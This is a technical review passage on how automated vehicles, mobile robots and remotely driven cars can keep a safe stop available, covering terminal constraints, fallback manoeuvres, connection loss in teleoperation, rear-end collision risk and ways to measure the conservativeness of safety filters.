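The second case depends on an outdated forecast. The old stop remains valid because the forecast covered everything the person could do from the moment of measurement, including whatever they have done since. A newer measurement can only narrow the range of possibilities. If the planner had checked the stop only against the person's most likely movement, an unexpected movement could have made it invalid when the robot needed it.

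The proof rests on six premises:

1. The vehicle starts at rest in a place where it can stay.
2. The prediction contains whatever other road users actually do. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which uses the same cycle for automated cars with a blocked view, assumes that its prediction is exact or too wide. In practice it limits the prediction by traffic rules, as Pek and Althoff do, so a driver who breaks the rules can falsify this premise.
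3. The sensors detect every object that comes into view, and the prediction allows for people who are still out of sight. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point at or beyond the edge of the robot's view as an object that could move in any direction at top speed.
4. The vehicle follows its plan to within a known error. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles by that error.
5. The vehicle can hold the end state for as long as necessary.
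6. The brakes can carry out the stored stop without a further result from the planner. A verification that finishes late counts as a failure.

Given the sixth premise, a separate brake controller should hold the latest verified stop and start it when no newer plan arrives. If the same computer plans the motion and stores the stop, a crash can disable the planner and lose the stored stop.

Other planners look for an emergency plan only after the normal one has failed. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that plans recovery manoeuvres for automated cars, checks each candidate manoeuvre before the car follows it. If none passes, the car brakes, whether or not braking would pass the check. Braking will often be the best option left, but it is not guaranteed to avoid a collision. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three options for a planner that runs out of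 time: use its latest intermediate solution, reuse a safe part of the previous plan, or halt inside the permitted area. Reusing the previous plan works only until it runs out, unless it ends in a stop. If the planner starts calculating the halt only after the timeout, there may be no safe way to halt.

### Why a finite horizon is not enough

Many planners require only that the vehicle hit nothing within a fixed time ahead, called the horizon. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 11 m from a wall, can brake at 8 m/s² and plans one second ahead. Under full braking it covers 9.9 m in that second, so the planner accepts the plan as collision-free. But the car would then be 1.1 m from the wall, still moving at 21 km/h, and would need another 2.2 m to stop. If the car follows the plan, the planner finds no solution about 0.2 seconds later. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 12 m, so the collision was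 already unavoidable when the planner accepted the plan.

A planning horizon slightly longer than the longest stopping time lets the vehicle stop in time among fixed obstacles. In moving traffic, however, a plan can still end at full speed just short of a place where another car may pull out. Chaubey and colleagues note that without a suitable condition on the plan's final state, a designer may have to choose the horizon carefully, and that longer horizons take more computation.

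The usual repair is a *terminal constraint*, a condition on the last state of the plan. Suppose a plan consists of the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}, and its last state must lie in a controlled invariant set T. After the vehicle has carried out u₀, the planner can always fall back on

u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, u_T,

where u_T is a command that keeps the vehicle in T. The old plan has already shown that the first part is free of collisions, and u_T exists because T is a controlled invariant set. A solution now therefore guarantees one at the next step, which is recursive feasibility. The solver may choose a better plan, but it always has this one. Disturbances require tighter constraints here too.

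The simplest choice for T is the set of states at rest, but it can limit speed severely. With a one-second horizon and braking at 8 m/s², a car could never exceed 8 m/s (29 km/h), even on an empty road, because every plan must bring it to a stop within that second. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) rejects such a rule as too restrictive. Instead, it caps the speed at the end of the plan and requires enough room there to brake from the capped speed. The car can then still be moving when the plan ends and stop beyond the horizon.

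### Parallel autonomy

In *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues built a shared-control planner with a horizon of nearly nine seconds. A person drives, and the automation changes the steering and acceleration as little as possible while keeping the predicted motion free of collisions. *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* (2017) extends this work.

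At each future time t, the planner minimises

J = βw(t)J_h + (1 − w(t))J_t.

J_h is the weighted squared difference between the planned steering angle and acceleration and those the driver is currently requesting. J_t penalises distance from the lane centre, strong control inputs and fast turning, and rewards speed along the road. The weight w(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after half a second, and β is 500. The driver's term, J_h, therefore has the larger weight for about the first 1.35 seconds of the plan, and the automation's term, J_t, has the larger weight after that.

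This means the designers do not have to predict what the driver will want several seconds later. The car carries out only the first command of each plan before it replans, so what the driver wants now strongly influences what the car does. The later part of the plan shows whether the car has some way to continue without a collision.

The planner must obey a model of the car, stay within the road and keep out of an ellipse around every other road user. The ellipse grows, up to a cap, as the forecast becomes less certain, and its size also depends on the collision probability the designer accepts. These constraints take priority over J, so if a driver tries to accelerate into crossing traffic, the planner does not allow that acceleration.

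Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, with a person at a steering wheel and pedals. No collisions occurred in 50 random versions of a left turn across traffic, or in 100 in the longer paper, although the researchers deliberately gave commands that would otherwise have caused crashes. They measured how much the planner intervened by averaging the changes it made to steering and acceleration, with 100 per cent as the largest possible change. Intervention averaged 23 per cent and peaked at 71 per cent for an aggressive driver, compared with an average of 3 per cent and a peak of 16 per cent for a calm driver. When the aggressive driver tried to force a way into the junction, the planner stopped the car, let the other traffic pass and then allowed the turn.

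These are good results, but 100 trials without a collision are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. The planner also has no terminal constraint, so the last state has to satisfy only the same conditions as every other state. The reward for speed even favours plans that end at high speed. Schwarting and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee safety only up to the horizon and only if the solver finds a solution, and leave recursive feasibility to future work.

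With a more detailed tyre model, their solver sometimes found no solution among moving obstacles, so they used that model only in static surroundings. The obvious remedy would be to require each plan to end in a possible stop and to keep the last verified plan in reserve. The guarantee would still be probabilistic unless the stop also had to avoid every place that others could reach.

### The dynamic window approach and PASSAVOID

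The dynamic window approach, which steered RHINO, can be seen as a very short version of the planning cycle in which the plan is a single velocity. Because it treats every object as stationary, a stop that passes its check may take the robot into the path of someone walking.

PASSAVOID, a planner by Bouraine and colleagues, accounts for moving objects. It avoids *braking inevitable collision states*, from which every braking manoeuvre leads to a collision before the robot stops. At each step it tests a sample of commands. A command is admissible if the resulting motion is collision-free and does not end in such a state.

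Bouraine and colleagues point out that planners which sample commands, such as the dynamic window approach, may miss the safe ones. If the only safe choice is to brake while turning left by 10 degrees, a sample that contains only 0 and 20 degrees makes the robot appear trapped. PASSAVOID therefore always adds the first command of a known safe braking manoeuvre to its sample. This manoeuvre must keep its commands constant over each time step, since the robot can change them only between steps. After the first command, the remainder of the manoeuvre still brings the robot safely to a stop, so the next step also has an admissible command. The proof has the same structure as Pek and Althoff's.

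In one simulation, an object moves towards a robot that cannot leave the line between the object and a wall. The robot slows down, reverses until it is near the wall, and stops. The object hits the robot after seven seconds, when the robot is at rest, as passive safety requires. In another simulation, 22 objects move about without reacting to anything. The robot has some collisions, but it is always at rest when they happen.

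Some of these collisions may have been avoidable, because PASSAVOID chooses only the next command and cannot plan a way out of a closing gap. Computing time is another limit. Checking for a braking inevitable collision state took 138 milliseconds on average with 22 objects on a laptop of the time, and the computation grows with the number of sampled commands. In *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, Bouraine, Fraichard and colleagues plan further ahead, computing longer stretches of motion towards a goal under the same safety condition.

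### When the fallback is a swerve

An earlier planner, from Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, always has an emergency manoeuvre that stops the car. Pek and Althoff's planner also allows a swerve into the next lane. It first checks whether braking alone avoids a collision, because passengers tend to prefer braking, and considers a swerve only if braking is not enough.

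The swerve matters mostly at high speed. Suppose a car can brake or accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² and has to move 3.5 m to reach the next lane, which takes 0.94 seconds. Without reaction time, the distances it needs before a stationary obstacle are as follows:

| Speed | To brake | To swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 7.8 m |
| 54 km/h | 14 m | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 26 m |

A planner that accepts swerves can let the car drive 22 m closer at 100 km/h. But the car then no longer satisfies the stopping requirement, so an engineer who has promised a stop should accept only states from which braking alone is enough.

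Pek and Althoff also let a car follow another at a distance of

v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ,

where v and a are the speed and braking deceleration of the car behind, v_b and a_b are those of the car in front, and δ is the reaction time of the brakes. This version of the formula applies if the car in front can brake at least as hard. If both drive at 50 km/h with equal brakes and δ is 0.3 seconds, the first two terms cancel and 4.2 m is enough. The follower can stop behind a leader that brakes fully. If the leader runs into the back of a traffic jam and stops dead, the follower hits it. Pek and Althoff exclude this case because the other driver would have broken traffic rules, which settles who is to blame but does not protect the passengers.

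To calculate fallbacks quickly, they plan the speed first and then the steering, so that each is an optimisation problem a computer can solve reliably. This separation can miss manoeuvres that need closely combined braking and steering. When it does, the car uses its previous fallback. For comfort, they also add slack variables that soften two limits on how hard the car should brake. The physical limit and the collision constraints stay strict, so these variables do not weaken the guarantee, unlike the slack in some safety filters.

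### Safe-envelope steering

A car that slides sideways may be unable to stop where its planner expects. In *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, Brown, Funke and colleagues (2016) therefore keep an automated car within two sets of permitted states, called envelopes. One keeps the car stable and the other keeps it clear of obstacles. Erlien, Funke and Gerdes (2014) had already used predictive control to share steering with a driver. In their simulations of aggressive manoeuvres, stability and collision avoidance sometimes conflicted, so a designer has to decide beforehand which has priority.

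Erlien, Fujita and Gerdes developed a related method that keeps the sideways force on the front tyres close to what the driver's steering requests. As Schwarting and colleagues describe it, the method plans steering at a constant speed. This simplifies the calculation, but a plan at constant speed cannot end in a stop. If the obstacle envelope ahead closes completely, steering cannot prevent a collision and a separate system has to brake. To keep a safe stop possible, that system must intervene while braking can still stop the car in time.

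Recent work lets the driver use more of the car's ability. TRI's *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024) defines an envelope of states in which some control action can still stabilise the car, including states in which it would spin without correction. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on a real car while a driver and the automation drifted it together on a closed course, and the method kept the car in states from which it could recover. This protects against spinning out, but a planner would still need to add the room needed for recovery to its stopping distance.

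### The operator's wish and the stop

These planners differ in how they represent what the operator wants and in what they do when obeying the operator would make a stop impossible. The dynamic window approach, PASSAVOID, and Pek and Althoff's method had no operator, so the table describes an adaptation of each to shared control.

| Method | How the operator's wish enters | What happens when it conflicts with the stop |
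|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach | Closeness to the operator's velocity replaces the robot's own score | The robot takes the closest velocity from which it can stop |
| PASSAVOID | The operator's command ranks the admissible commands | The robot takes the closest admissible command, which may be the start of its braking manoeuvre |
| Parallel autonomy | Present steering and acceleration, with a weight that fades along the plan | The constraints override the driver up to the horizon, but no condition ensures a stop beyond it |
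| Safe-envelope steering | The driver's steering | The car steers within the envelope, and braking needs a separate system |
| Fail-safe planning | A motion extended from the operator's command | The car follows the motion up to its time to react, then carries out the fallback |
| Chaubey and colleagues (2025) | The present command only | A one-step filter picks the nearest safe command |

To plan further ahead, the planner must predict what the operator will do next. A wrong prediction can cause needless braking, but it does not endanger the stop, because the vehicle verifies every plan. For example, if the planner assumes that a wheelchair user will drive straight on when they are about to turn into a doorway, it may reject the plan because of a person farther down the corridor. Planning the turn as a second candidate would avoid this, but would require another verification in each cycle.

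The operator may also want to drive on while the vehicle carries out its fallback. Pek and Althoff let their car return to normal driving as soon as it has verified a new motion. In shared control, the operator's new command should have to pass the same check. Until it does, the vehicle keeps braking, even if the operator can see that the way is clear.

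## Stopping safely when a remote operator loses the connection

A remote operator drives using delayed images. Tang Chen (2015), in *Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles*, reports that sending an image and returning a command over a 4G network took 138 milliseconds on average, ranging from 102 to 445. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.9 m in the average time and 6.2 m in the longest, and the operator's reaction time adds to that distance.

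The link can also fail altogether. Tunnels and remote areas have poor reception, a network cell covers less ground when many people use it, and a moving vehicle regularly has to change cells. Nobody can predict when the link will fail, and the last command to arrive before it does may have been to accelerate. The vehicle must therefore be able to begin and finish a stop by itself from any state.

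### Who keeps the path clear

Even a vehicle that cannot recognise obstacles can stop safely if the operator chooses its braking path in advance. Tang, Vetter and colleagues (2014), in *Teleoperated road vehicles*, call this path the free corridor. It is the strip of road the vehicle would cover if it began emergency braking now. The operator sees the corridor drawn over the camera image and must drive so that it stays clear of obstacles. If the connection fails, the vehicle brakes along the corridor.

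The vehicle then needs data only on its own motion and the grip of its tyres, and it must hold the predicted path while it brakes. Tang Chen calculated the path from circular arcs and from clothoids, which are curves that tighten or open at a steady rate. He compared fixed braking and steering commands with commands that correct for deviations from the path, in simulation and on a test car. He concluded that the method can bring the car to a safe state.

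*Safe Corridor* (Hoffmann, Majstorovic and Diermeyer, 2022) also leaves the choice of path to the operator, but the operator plans it implicitly, by driving. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a concept of Hoffmann's in which every steering wheel and pedal command becomes a trajectory that ends in a standstill. The vehicle always has the latest trajectory and can follow it to a standstill when the connection no longer meets the system's requirements.

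This resembles the planning cycle with a stored fallback, except that no program verifies the stop. In both corridors the operator is responsible for keeping the path clear, so the guarantee holds only if the operator is helpful until the link fails. If the operator overlooks a bollard in the corridor and the link then fails, the vehicle will follow its planned stop and hit the bollard.

### What a delay of 0.3 seconds adds

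Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s², but its brakes act 0.3 seconds after the link is lost because it must first detect that commands have stopped arriving and then build up brake force. During this delay the car continues at its old speed v, so the corridor must be v × 0.3 s longer.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in 0.3 s | Corridor needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 2.5 m | 6.8 m | 58% |
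| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 4.2 m | 16.2 m | 35% |

The car travels farther during the delay at 50 km/h, but that distance is a larger share of the corridor at 30 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and delay distance only in proportion to it. Leaving out the delay is a serious mistake at either speed. If the operator keeps only the braking distance clear and an object stands just beyond it, a car travelling at 30 km/h hits the object at about 23 km/h, and one travelling at 50 km/h hits it at about 29 km/h.

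These figures assume that the car holds its speed during the delay. If it keeps following a last command to accelerate at 2 m/s², the delay adds 5.3 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h instead of 4.2 m. The car can avoid most of this increase by releasing the accelerator as soon as a command is overdue.

If the image on the screen is also 0.3 seconds old, the car is already 4.2 m beyond where the camera took it, so a corridor drawn from that place has to reach 20.4 m ahead. *The Predictive Corridor* (Graf et al., 2020) combines the free corridor with a display that predicts where the vehicle is now. The prediction corrects for the vehicle's own motion, but it cannot show a person who stepped into the road after the camera took the picture.

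### Controllers that limit the remote driver

To rely less on the operator, the vehicle has to detect obstacles itself. *Development of an Emergency Braking System for Teleoperated Vehicles* (Wallner, Tang and Lienkamp, 2014) describes a system that tracks moving objects with a laser scanner on the vehicle and brakes for those that emerge too late for the operator to react. Schitz (2022) describes an onboard cruise control that changes the operator's speed commands when the operator misjudges the free space or communication is late or interrupted.

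A speed controller that assumes the vehicle will stay in its lane can fail if the operator suddenly steers out of it. Schimpe, Majstorovic and Diermeyer (2022), in *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving*, therefore define a safe state as one from which the vehicle can stop safely whatever the operator does with the steering wheel. Their controller leaves the steering alone and limits only the speed. Twenty times a second, it does the following:

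1. It predicts a set of paths from the present position. On each path the operator turns the wheel at a different constant rate, from fastest left to fastest right, while the vehicle brakes evenly to a standstill in two seconds.
2. It measures how far the vehicle can travel along each path before it touches an obstacle, and keeps the shortest of these distances.
3. It plans one course of speed that stays within that distance, aims to end at rest and limits the sideways acceleration even if the operator turns the wheel as sharply as possible.
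4. It sends the first speed of this plan to the vehicle.

One speed plan thus has to work for every steering action considered, which is a stronger requirement than having a separate plan for each action. This helps when the link is lost, because the controller has already allowed for the vehicle holding its last steering angle. Schimpe and colleagues did not test a lost link, but the benefit follows from their definition.

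In simulation, an operator model drove a vehicle at 5 m/s along a straight line past obstacles placed progressively closer to the line. The first controller slowed the vehicle to about 4 m/s near the second obstacle and 2 m/s near the third, although the line was clear. It stopped the vehicle before the fourth, which could be passed only by steering aside. A second controller, which could also override the steering, passed the first three obstacles at full speed, steered slightly around the fourth and stopped before the fifth, which blocked the line. An operator would find the second controller more convenient, but the first leaves the choice of path to the operator.

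Schimpe and colleagues also drove a one-tenth-scale model car by remote control. When the operator steered towards an obstacle, the controller stopped the car. The method does not yet guarantee a safe stop on a road, for two reasons. The controller treats all obstacles as stationary. It also strongly favours plans that end with the car at rest but does not require them, so the method lacks recursive feasibility.

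### Sending a whole path

In trajectory guidance, the operator sends the vehicle a path and a speed for each point on it, and the vehicle steers itself. A late packet matters much less because the operator is no longer correcting the vehicle's motion from moment to moment. Tang Chen describes an early version by Gnatzig and colleagues in which the operator confirms short stretches of path, and the vehicle stops at the end of the last confirmed stretch if the next one doesn't arrive.

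*Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) presents a version for longer paths. The operator clicks on six or seven points over about 60 m, and a program joins them with a smooth curve and adds the speeds. The vehicle checks the result for feasibility and safety, then sets off once the operator has looked at the traffic again and approved. At each time step, the vehicle generates a new emergency manoeuvre, which it carries out if the operator presses a stop button or the link fails. Stopping only at the end of the path would not be enough, because at the trial's top speed of 5 km/h the vehicle could drive on for 43 seconds with nobody watching.

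One experienced operator took a prototype taxi with passengers around a construction site on a test track, seven times with a steering wheel and pedals and then seven times by trajectory guidance. Trajectory guidance took longer, averaging 72.6 seconds against 56.7, because planning took 21.4 seconds. The driving itself was about 10 per cent faster, and the paths stayed farther from the obstacles. Practice may explain some of the gain in driving time, because the operator used trajectory guidance second.

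The trial provides little evidence about emergency stops. None occurred during the 14 runs, though Majstorovic and colleagues had tested them beforehand, including for a lost connection. At 5 km/h, a car with good brakes stops within about 12 cm. The operator was also still responsible for watching the traffic, and a collision avoidance module was left for future work.

Their vehicle, which used a private network, treated the link as lost after 80 milliseconds. That threshold could cause many needless stops on a public network. If the command delay jumps from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the vehicle receives nothing for about 0.3 seconds even though the connection still exists. A longer threshold avoids such stops but lengthens the corridor by 1.4 m for every tenth of a second at 50 km/h. Needless stops are more than a nuisance because stopping can endanger others.

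### The car behind

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, examined what happens when a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection and brakes immediately while another car is close behind. They used drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h speed limit and selected the moments when a car or van was clearly following another vehicle. This gave them about 186,000 starting scenes with real speeds and gaps. In each scene, they simulated a loss of connection in the vehicle in front.

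That vehicle braked to a standstill at either 3.41 m/s², a value from road standards that lies between ordinary and emergency braking, or half that rate. The driver behind reacted after 0 to 2.5 seconds and could brake at up to 3.41 m/s². Brettin, Braun and colleagues modelled this driver in two ways. In the first model, the driver brakes at the full 3.41 m/s² as soon as the reaction time is over. In the second, the intelligent driver model from traffic research, the driver adjusts braking to the situation and often starts more gently. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

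| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front brakes at 3.41 m/s², driver behind brakes fully | Same, intelligent driver model | Front brakes at 1.71 m/s², driver behind brakes fully | Same, intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

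If two cars have the same speed and equally good brakes, the safe gap under Pek and Althoff's formula is just the distance the following car covers during the reaction time. At 50 km/h and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, this is 20.8 m, more than many drivers leave in town. Improving the brakes equally on both cars does not shorten this gap. When Brettin, Braun and colleagues raised both decelerations to 6.5 m/s², using the intelligent driver model and a reaction time of 1 second, 10.3 per cent of the scenes still ended in a collision.

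If the front car brakes more gently, the car behind it needs a smaller gap. When the front car brakes at a and the follower can brake at 2a, the gap needed is a times the square of the follower's reaction time, as long as both cars are still moving when their speeds become equal. With a = 1.71 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 3.8 m. But braking at a instead of 2a doubles the front car's stopping distance from 50 km/h, from 28 to 56 m, so the car is more likely to hit something ahead or leave its lane.

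Brettin, Braun and colleagues judged immediate straight-line braking unsafe mainly because the driver behind cannot anticipate it. That driver can see a red light or a child at the kerb, but not a lost radio link. Drivers follow each other closely every day, so a rear-end collision would not require a rare coincidence. A human driver would seldom brake this hard without a visible reason, so these collisions would add to those that already happen.

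They also argue that the harm can be serious. On a common severity scale for cars, rear impacts above 4 to 10 km/h count as causing at least light injuries. If a car follows 15 m behind at 50 km/h, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both vehicles brake equally hard, it hits the vehicle in front at a relative speed of about 18 km/h. If a heavy lorry followed that closely, the collision would be far more dangerous for passengers in the remotely driven car.

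The percentages are not accident rates, as Brettin, Braun and colleagues note, because they did not model how often a link fails or how often somebody follows closely. Many of the 186,000 scenes are successive video frames of the same two cars, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The 2-second reaction time is meant to cover the great majority of drivers, and an attentive driver probably reacts in closer to 1 or 1.5 seconds. Even at those reaction times, up to 47 per cent of the scenes end in a collision when the front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s². This is enough to rule out the assumption that braking at once is harmless in town.

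One weakness of the free corridor is that it protects only the space in front of the vehicle. With a short corridor, the vehicle has to brake hard and the driver behind may hit it. Gentler braking needs a longer corridor, which the operator may be unable to keep clear among parked cars and roadworks. Braking at 1.71 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, a vehicle needs 61 m of clear road at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h it needs 23 m, which is far easier to find on a city street.

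Existing driver assistance cannot take over when a remote operator loses the connection. Automatic emergency braking reduces the harm of an imminent collision, but it does not drive the car to a suitable place to stop. Systems that steer and keep a distance from the vehicle ahead need a driver to supervise them, which the remote operator can no longer do.

### Remote driving only where the vehicle can stop itself

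*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, May 2026) proposes allowing remote driving only in conditions where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator or the link. These conditions would make up the operational design domain for remote driving, which is the set of conditions, such as types of road, speeds and weather, for which engineers have designed the driving system.

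The rule is meant to prevent a popular use of remote operators. An automated car reaches a construction site, which is outside the domain its automation was designed for, and an operator takes over and drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to fall back on that same automation. It may stop safely, but it may also brake as hard as it can or hit a worker. Brettin, Salem and colleagues call this an undefined state and consider the risk unreasonable.

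They would let the operator drive through the site only if some system on the vehicle can bring it to an acceptable stop there. This can be a dedicated system that never has to complete a journey, but it must perceive its surroundings and choose a manoeuvre that suits them, since a stop that ignores the traffic is not acceptable. As the vehicle approaches the edge of the permitted domain, it must either hand control back to automation that can handle the conditions or begin its stopping manoeuvre while still inside. If the operator crosses the edge unnoticed, an acceptable stop is no longer guaranteed.

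The worked example is a vehicle on a German highway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The automation can drive in dry weather but not in rain. The system for the minimal risk manoeuvre also works in rain, so a remote operator may take over when rain begins. Neither system can handle snow, so an authority could permit the vehicle in summer, when snow is very unlikely, and refuse it in winter. Under the usual reasoning, the operator would have taken over in snow too, and a lost connection would have left the vehicle with no system designed to stop it in those conditions.

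Operators today mostly choose their areas by the quality of the network. Brettin, Salem and colleagues describe one framework that predicts how often the connection will fail in a new region before vehicles may drive there, and another that plans routes through good coverage and lowers the speed where the network is weak. These measures make a failure less likely, but the vehicle's maker does not control the radio masts and cannot rule one out. Under the proposal, the maker has to show that the vehicle can stop acceptably in every condition in which an operator may drive it, instead of showing that the link is reliable enough to be a safety component.

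This is more demanding. Brettin, Salem and colleagues accept that a vehicle able to do this has, in effect, a Level 4 system, one that needs no human driver as a fallback. Remote driving is often attractive because it seems to avoid the need to build such a system. A system that controls the vehicle only for the seconds before a stop should be easier to build than one that drives all day, but the proposal is a concept that has not been implemented or tested.

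The network still affects safety when a vehicle can stop by itself. Even a well-chosen stop carries some risk, and a vehicle that loses its link ten times a day takes that risk ten times. Brettin, Salem and colleagues treat good coverage mainly as a way to keep the vehicle moving, but it also reduces the number of these stops. An operator should therefore be required to have both a vehicle that can stop by itself and a link reliable enough that it seldom has to.

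Guidance and law partly address how a vehicle should stop when the connection fails. The 2023 British guide BSI Flex 1886 calls for enough self-driving ability on board to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails, and warns that stopping in a straight line is often not low-risk. Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving requires a system for such a manoeuvre, separate from automatic emergency braking, but does not specify what the system must be able to do.

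## Measuring and reducing conservativeness

A vehicle that never moves meets the stopping requirement but is useless. Rules that let it move while keeping a stop possible usually forbid more than they have to. A rule's *conservativeness* is how much speed, space or freedom it forbids that would have been safe to use. Some of this loss comes only from shortcuts in the calculation, and a developer can remove this part with better calculation. The rest reflects real uncertainty about people and roads, and reducing it always adds an assumption that may turn out to be false.

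### What to measure

The most direct measure of conservativeness is the share of safe states that a rule forbids. The safe states make up the maximal safe set, which here contains every state from which the robot can still stop. Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 2 m/s², but its rule assumes only 1 m/s². Among all combinations of speeds up to 2 m/s and distances up to 2 m from a wall, the rule forbids 20 per cent of the safe ones. If the developer counts distances up to 20 m, the same rule forbids only 1.7 per cent. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states the range, and it is more informative if states that the robot often visits are given more weight.

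For small models, a computer can find the maximal set and make this comparison. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) did so for a model with four state variables of a car keeping its lane at 108 km/h. Its method found sets almost as large as the maximal one in less than 0.3 per cent of the time needed to compute the maximal one, unless the bends were too sharp.

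Machines that steer by camera have far too many variables for this. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only a log of past commands, each labeled with whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards. Their filters work on a *latent*, a list of numbers into which a neural network compresses each observation. If two situations produce the same numbers, the filter cannot distinguish them. Mootz and colleagues group log entries with similar latents and commands into cells, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe entries whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

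If 300 of the 1,000 safe entries in a log share a cell with an unsafe entry, the overlap is 30 per cent. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 300 safe commands to refuse every unsafe one. In a visual navigation task, they compared latents from three kinds of training. Latents from a separate network trained only on the safety labels had the lowest overlap. At the same permitted rate of missed hazards, the filter using these latents refused the fewest safe commands and let the robot reach the most goals. The overlap depends on cell size, so it is useful for ranking latents on the same data but does not predict how often a finished filter will refuse a safe command.

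Developers often report a filter's intervention rate, which is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely operated robot whose filter changed the operator's command in 8.45 per cent of control cycles in one configuration and 26.78 per cent in another. According to the paper, the difference does not show which task was harder, because the robot's position and the time it spent near the boundary also varied. In each of the 12 attempts, the operator first used the correct switch and then deliberately steered towards the wrong one, so the filter was meant to make many of these interventions.

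An intervention was unnecessary if the operator's command would still have left a safe stop available. A developer can check this after a trip by replaying the log with that command. If the replay uses what pedestrians actually did, it counts an intervention as unnecessary whenever the pedestrian happened to stand still. If it instead allows for everything they could have done within the stated bounds, it counts only the interventions that those bounds did not require. This second count measures the interventions caused by shortcuts in the calculation, and the difference between the two counts measures those caused by the bounds themselves.

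*An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)* (2017) calls a supervisor *least restrictive* if it overrides drivers only when their requested commands would lead to an unsafe state. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) weakens this to a condition that a computer can meet by sampling. Its filter may intervene only if a randomly drawn plan has at most probability ε of being safe. Sometimes two supervisors can be compared by proof instead of by trial. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) proves that whenever its efficient supervisor overrides the drivers at a junction, a simpler supervisor would do so too.

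A safety filter can intervene early without intervening too much. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compared two filters on a real robot arm, one that looks ahead and one that considers only the distance to the obstacle. The look-ahead filter began correcting the motion 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while the distance-based filter began only about 0.1 seconds before. The arm avoided collisions with both filters, but the earlier corrections led to a shorter path beside the obstacle and smoother motion on every task. Developers should therefore record the size of each correction and the length of the detour as well as the number of interventions.

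All these figures are averages, which can hide a serious loss. A filter that refuses one command in a thousand makes a wheelchair nearly useless if that command is the one that takes the user into the bathroom. Measuring the share of tasks that operators fail to finish within a time limit would detect such losses.

### Speed with 20 m of clear view

Lost speed is often the measure that matters most to a vehicle's owner. Suppose a car has D metres of clear road ahead, brakes at b and starts to brake after t seconds. It covers vt before the brakes act and v²/(2b) afterwards, so its highest safe speed satisfies vt + v²/(2b) = D. Solving for v gives

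v = b(√(t² + 2D/b) − t).

With 20 m of clear view and braking at 6 m/s², the car may drive at up to about 52 km/h if the automation brakes after 0.2 seconds. If the operator has to brake and needs 1.5 seconds to react, the limit is 32 km/h. Driving a kilometre takes 70 seconds at the higher limit and 112 seconds at the lower one.

The lower limit is not conservative for a car that depends on its operator to brake, because that car could not stop in time at 40 km/h. The limit becomes conservative if the car has automatic brakes that act within 0.2 seconds but the rule still uses the operator's reaction time. Fast automatic braking can therefore allow a higher speed, but only if the designer trusts it enough to use its delay in the formula.

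### Where the excess caution comes from

The table starts with the 52 km/h limit and adds one cautious assumption at a time.

| Assumption added | Highest speed with 20 m of clear view |
|---|---|
| None: braking at 6 m/s² after 0.2 s, stationary obstacle | 52 km/h |
| The road may be wet, so the brakes may reach only 3 m/s² | 37 km/h |
| The brakes may take 0.5 s to act | 34 km/h |
| Simplified geometry makes 20 m count as 14.1 m | 28 km/h |
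| A person just out of view may walk towards the car at 2 m/s | 22 km/h |

If the road is dry, the brakes act quickly and nobody is there, the car drives 58 per cent slower than it safely could. Each cautious assumption seems reasonable by itself, and different engineers may have chosen them without seeing their combined effect.

The geometry is the easiest part to improve, because the factor of up to √2 in the distances of Mitsch and colleagues simplifies their proof but adds no safety. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that barrier functions designed by hand also forbid some safe states. Anevlavis and colleagues give several descriptions of the commands a filter may permit, and the more conservative ones are easier to compute.

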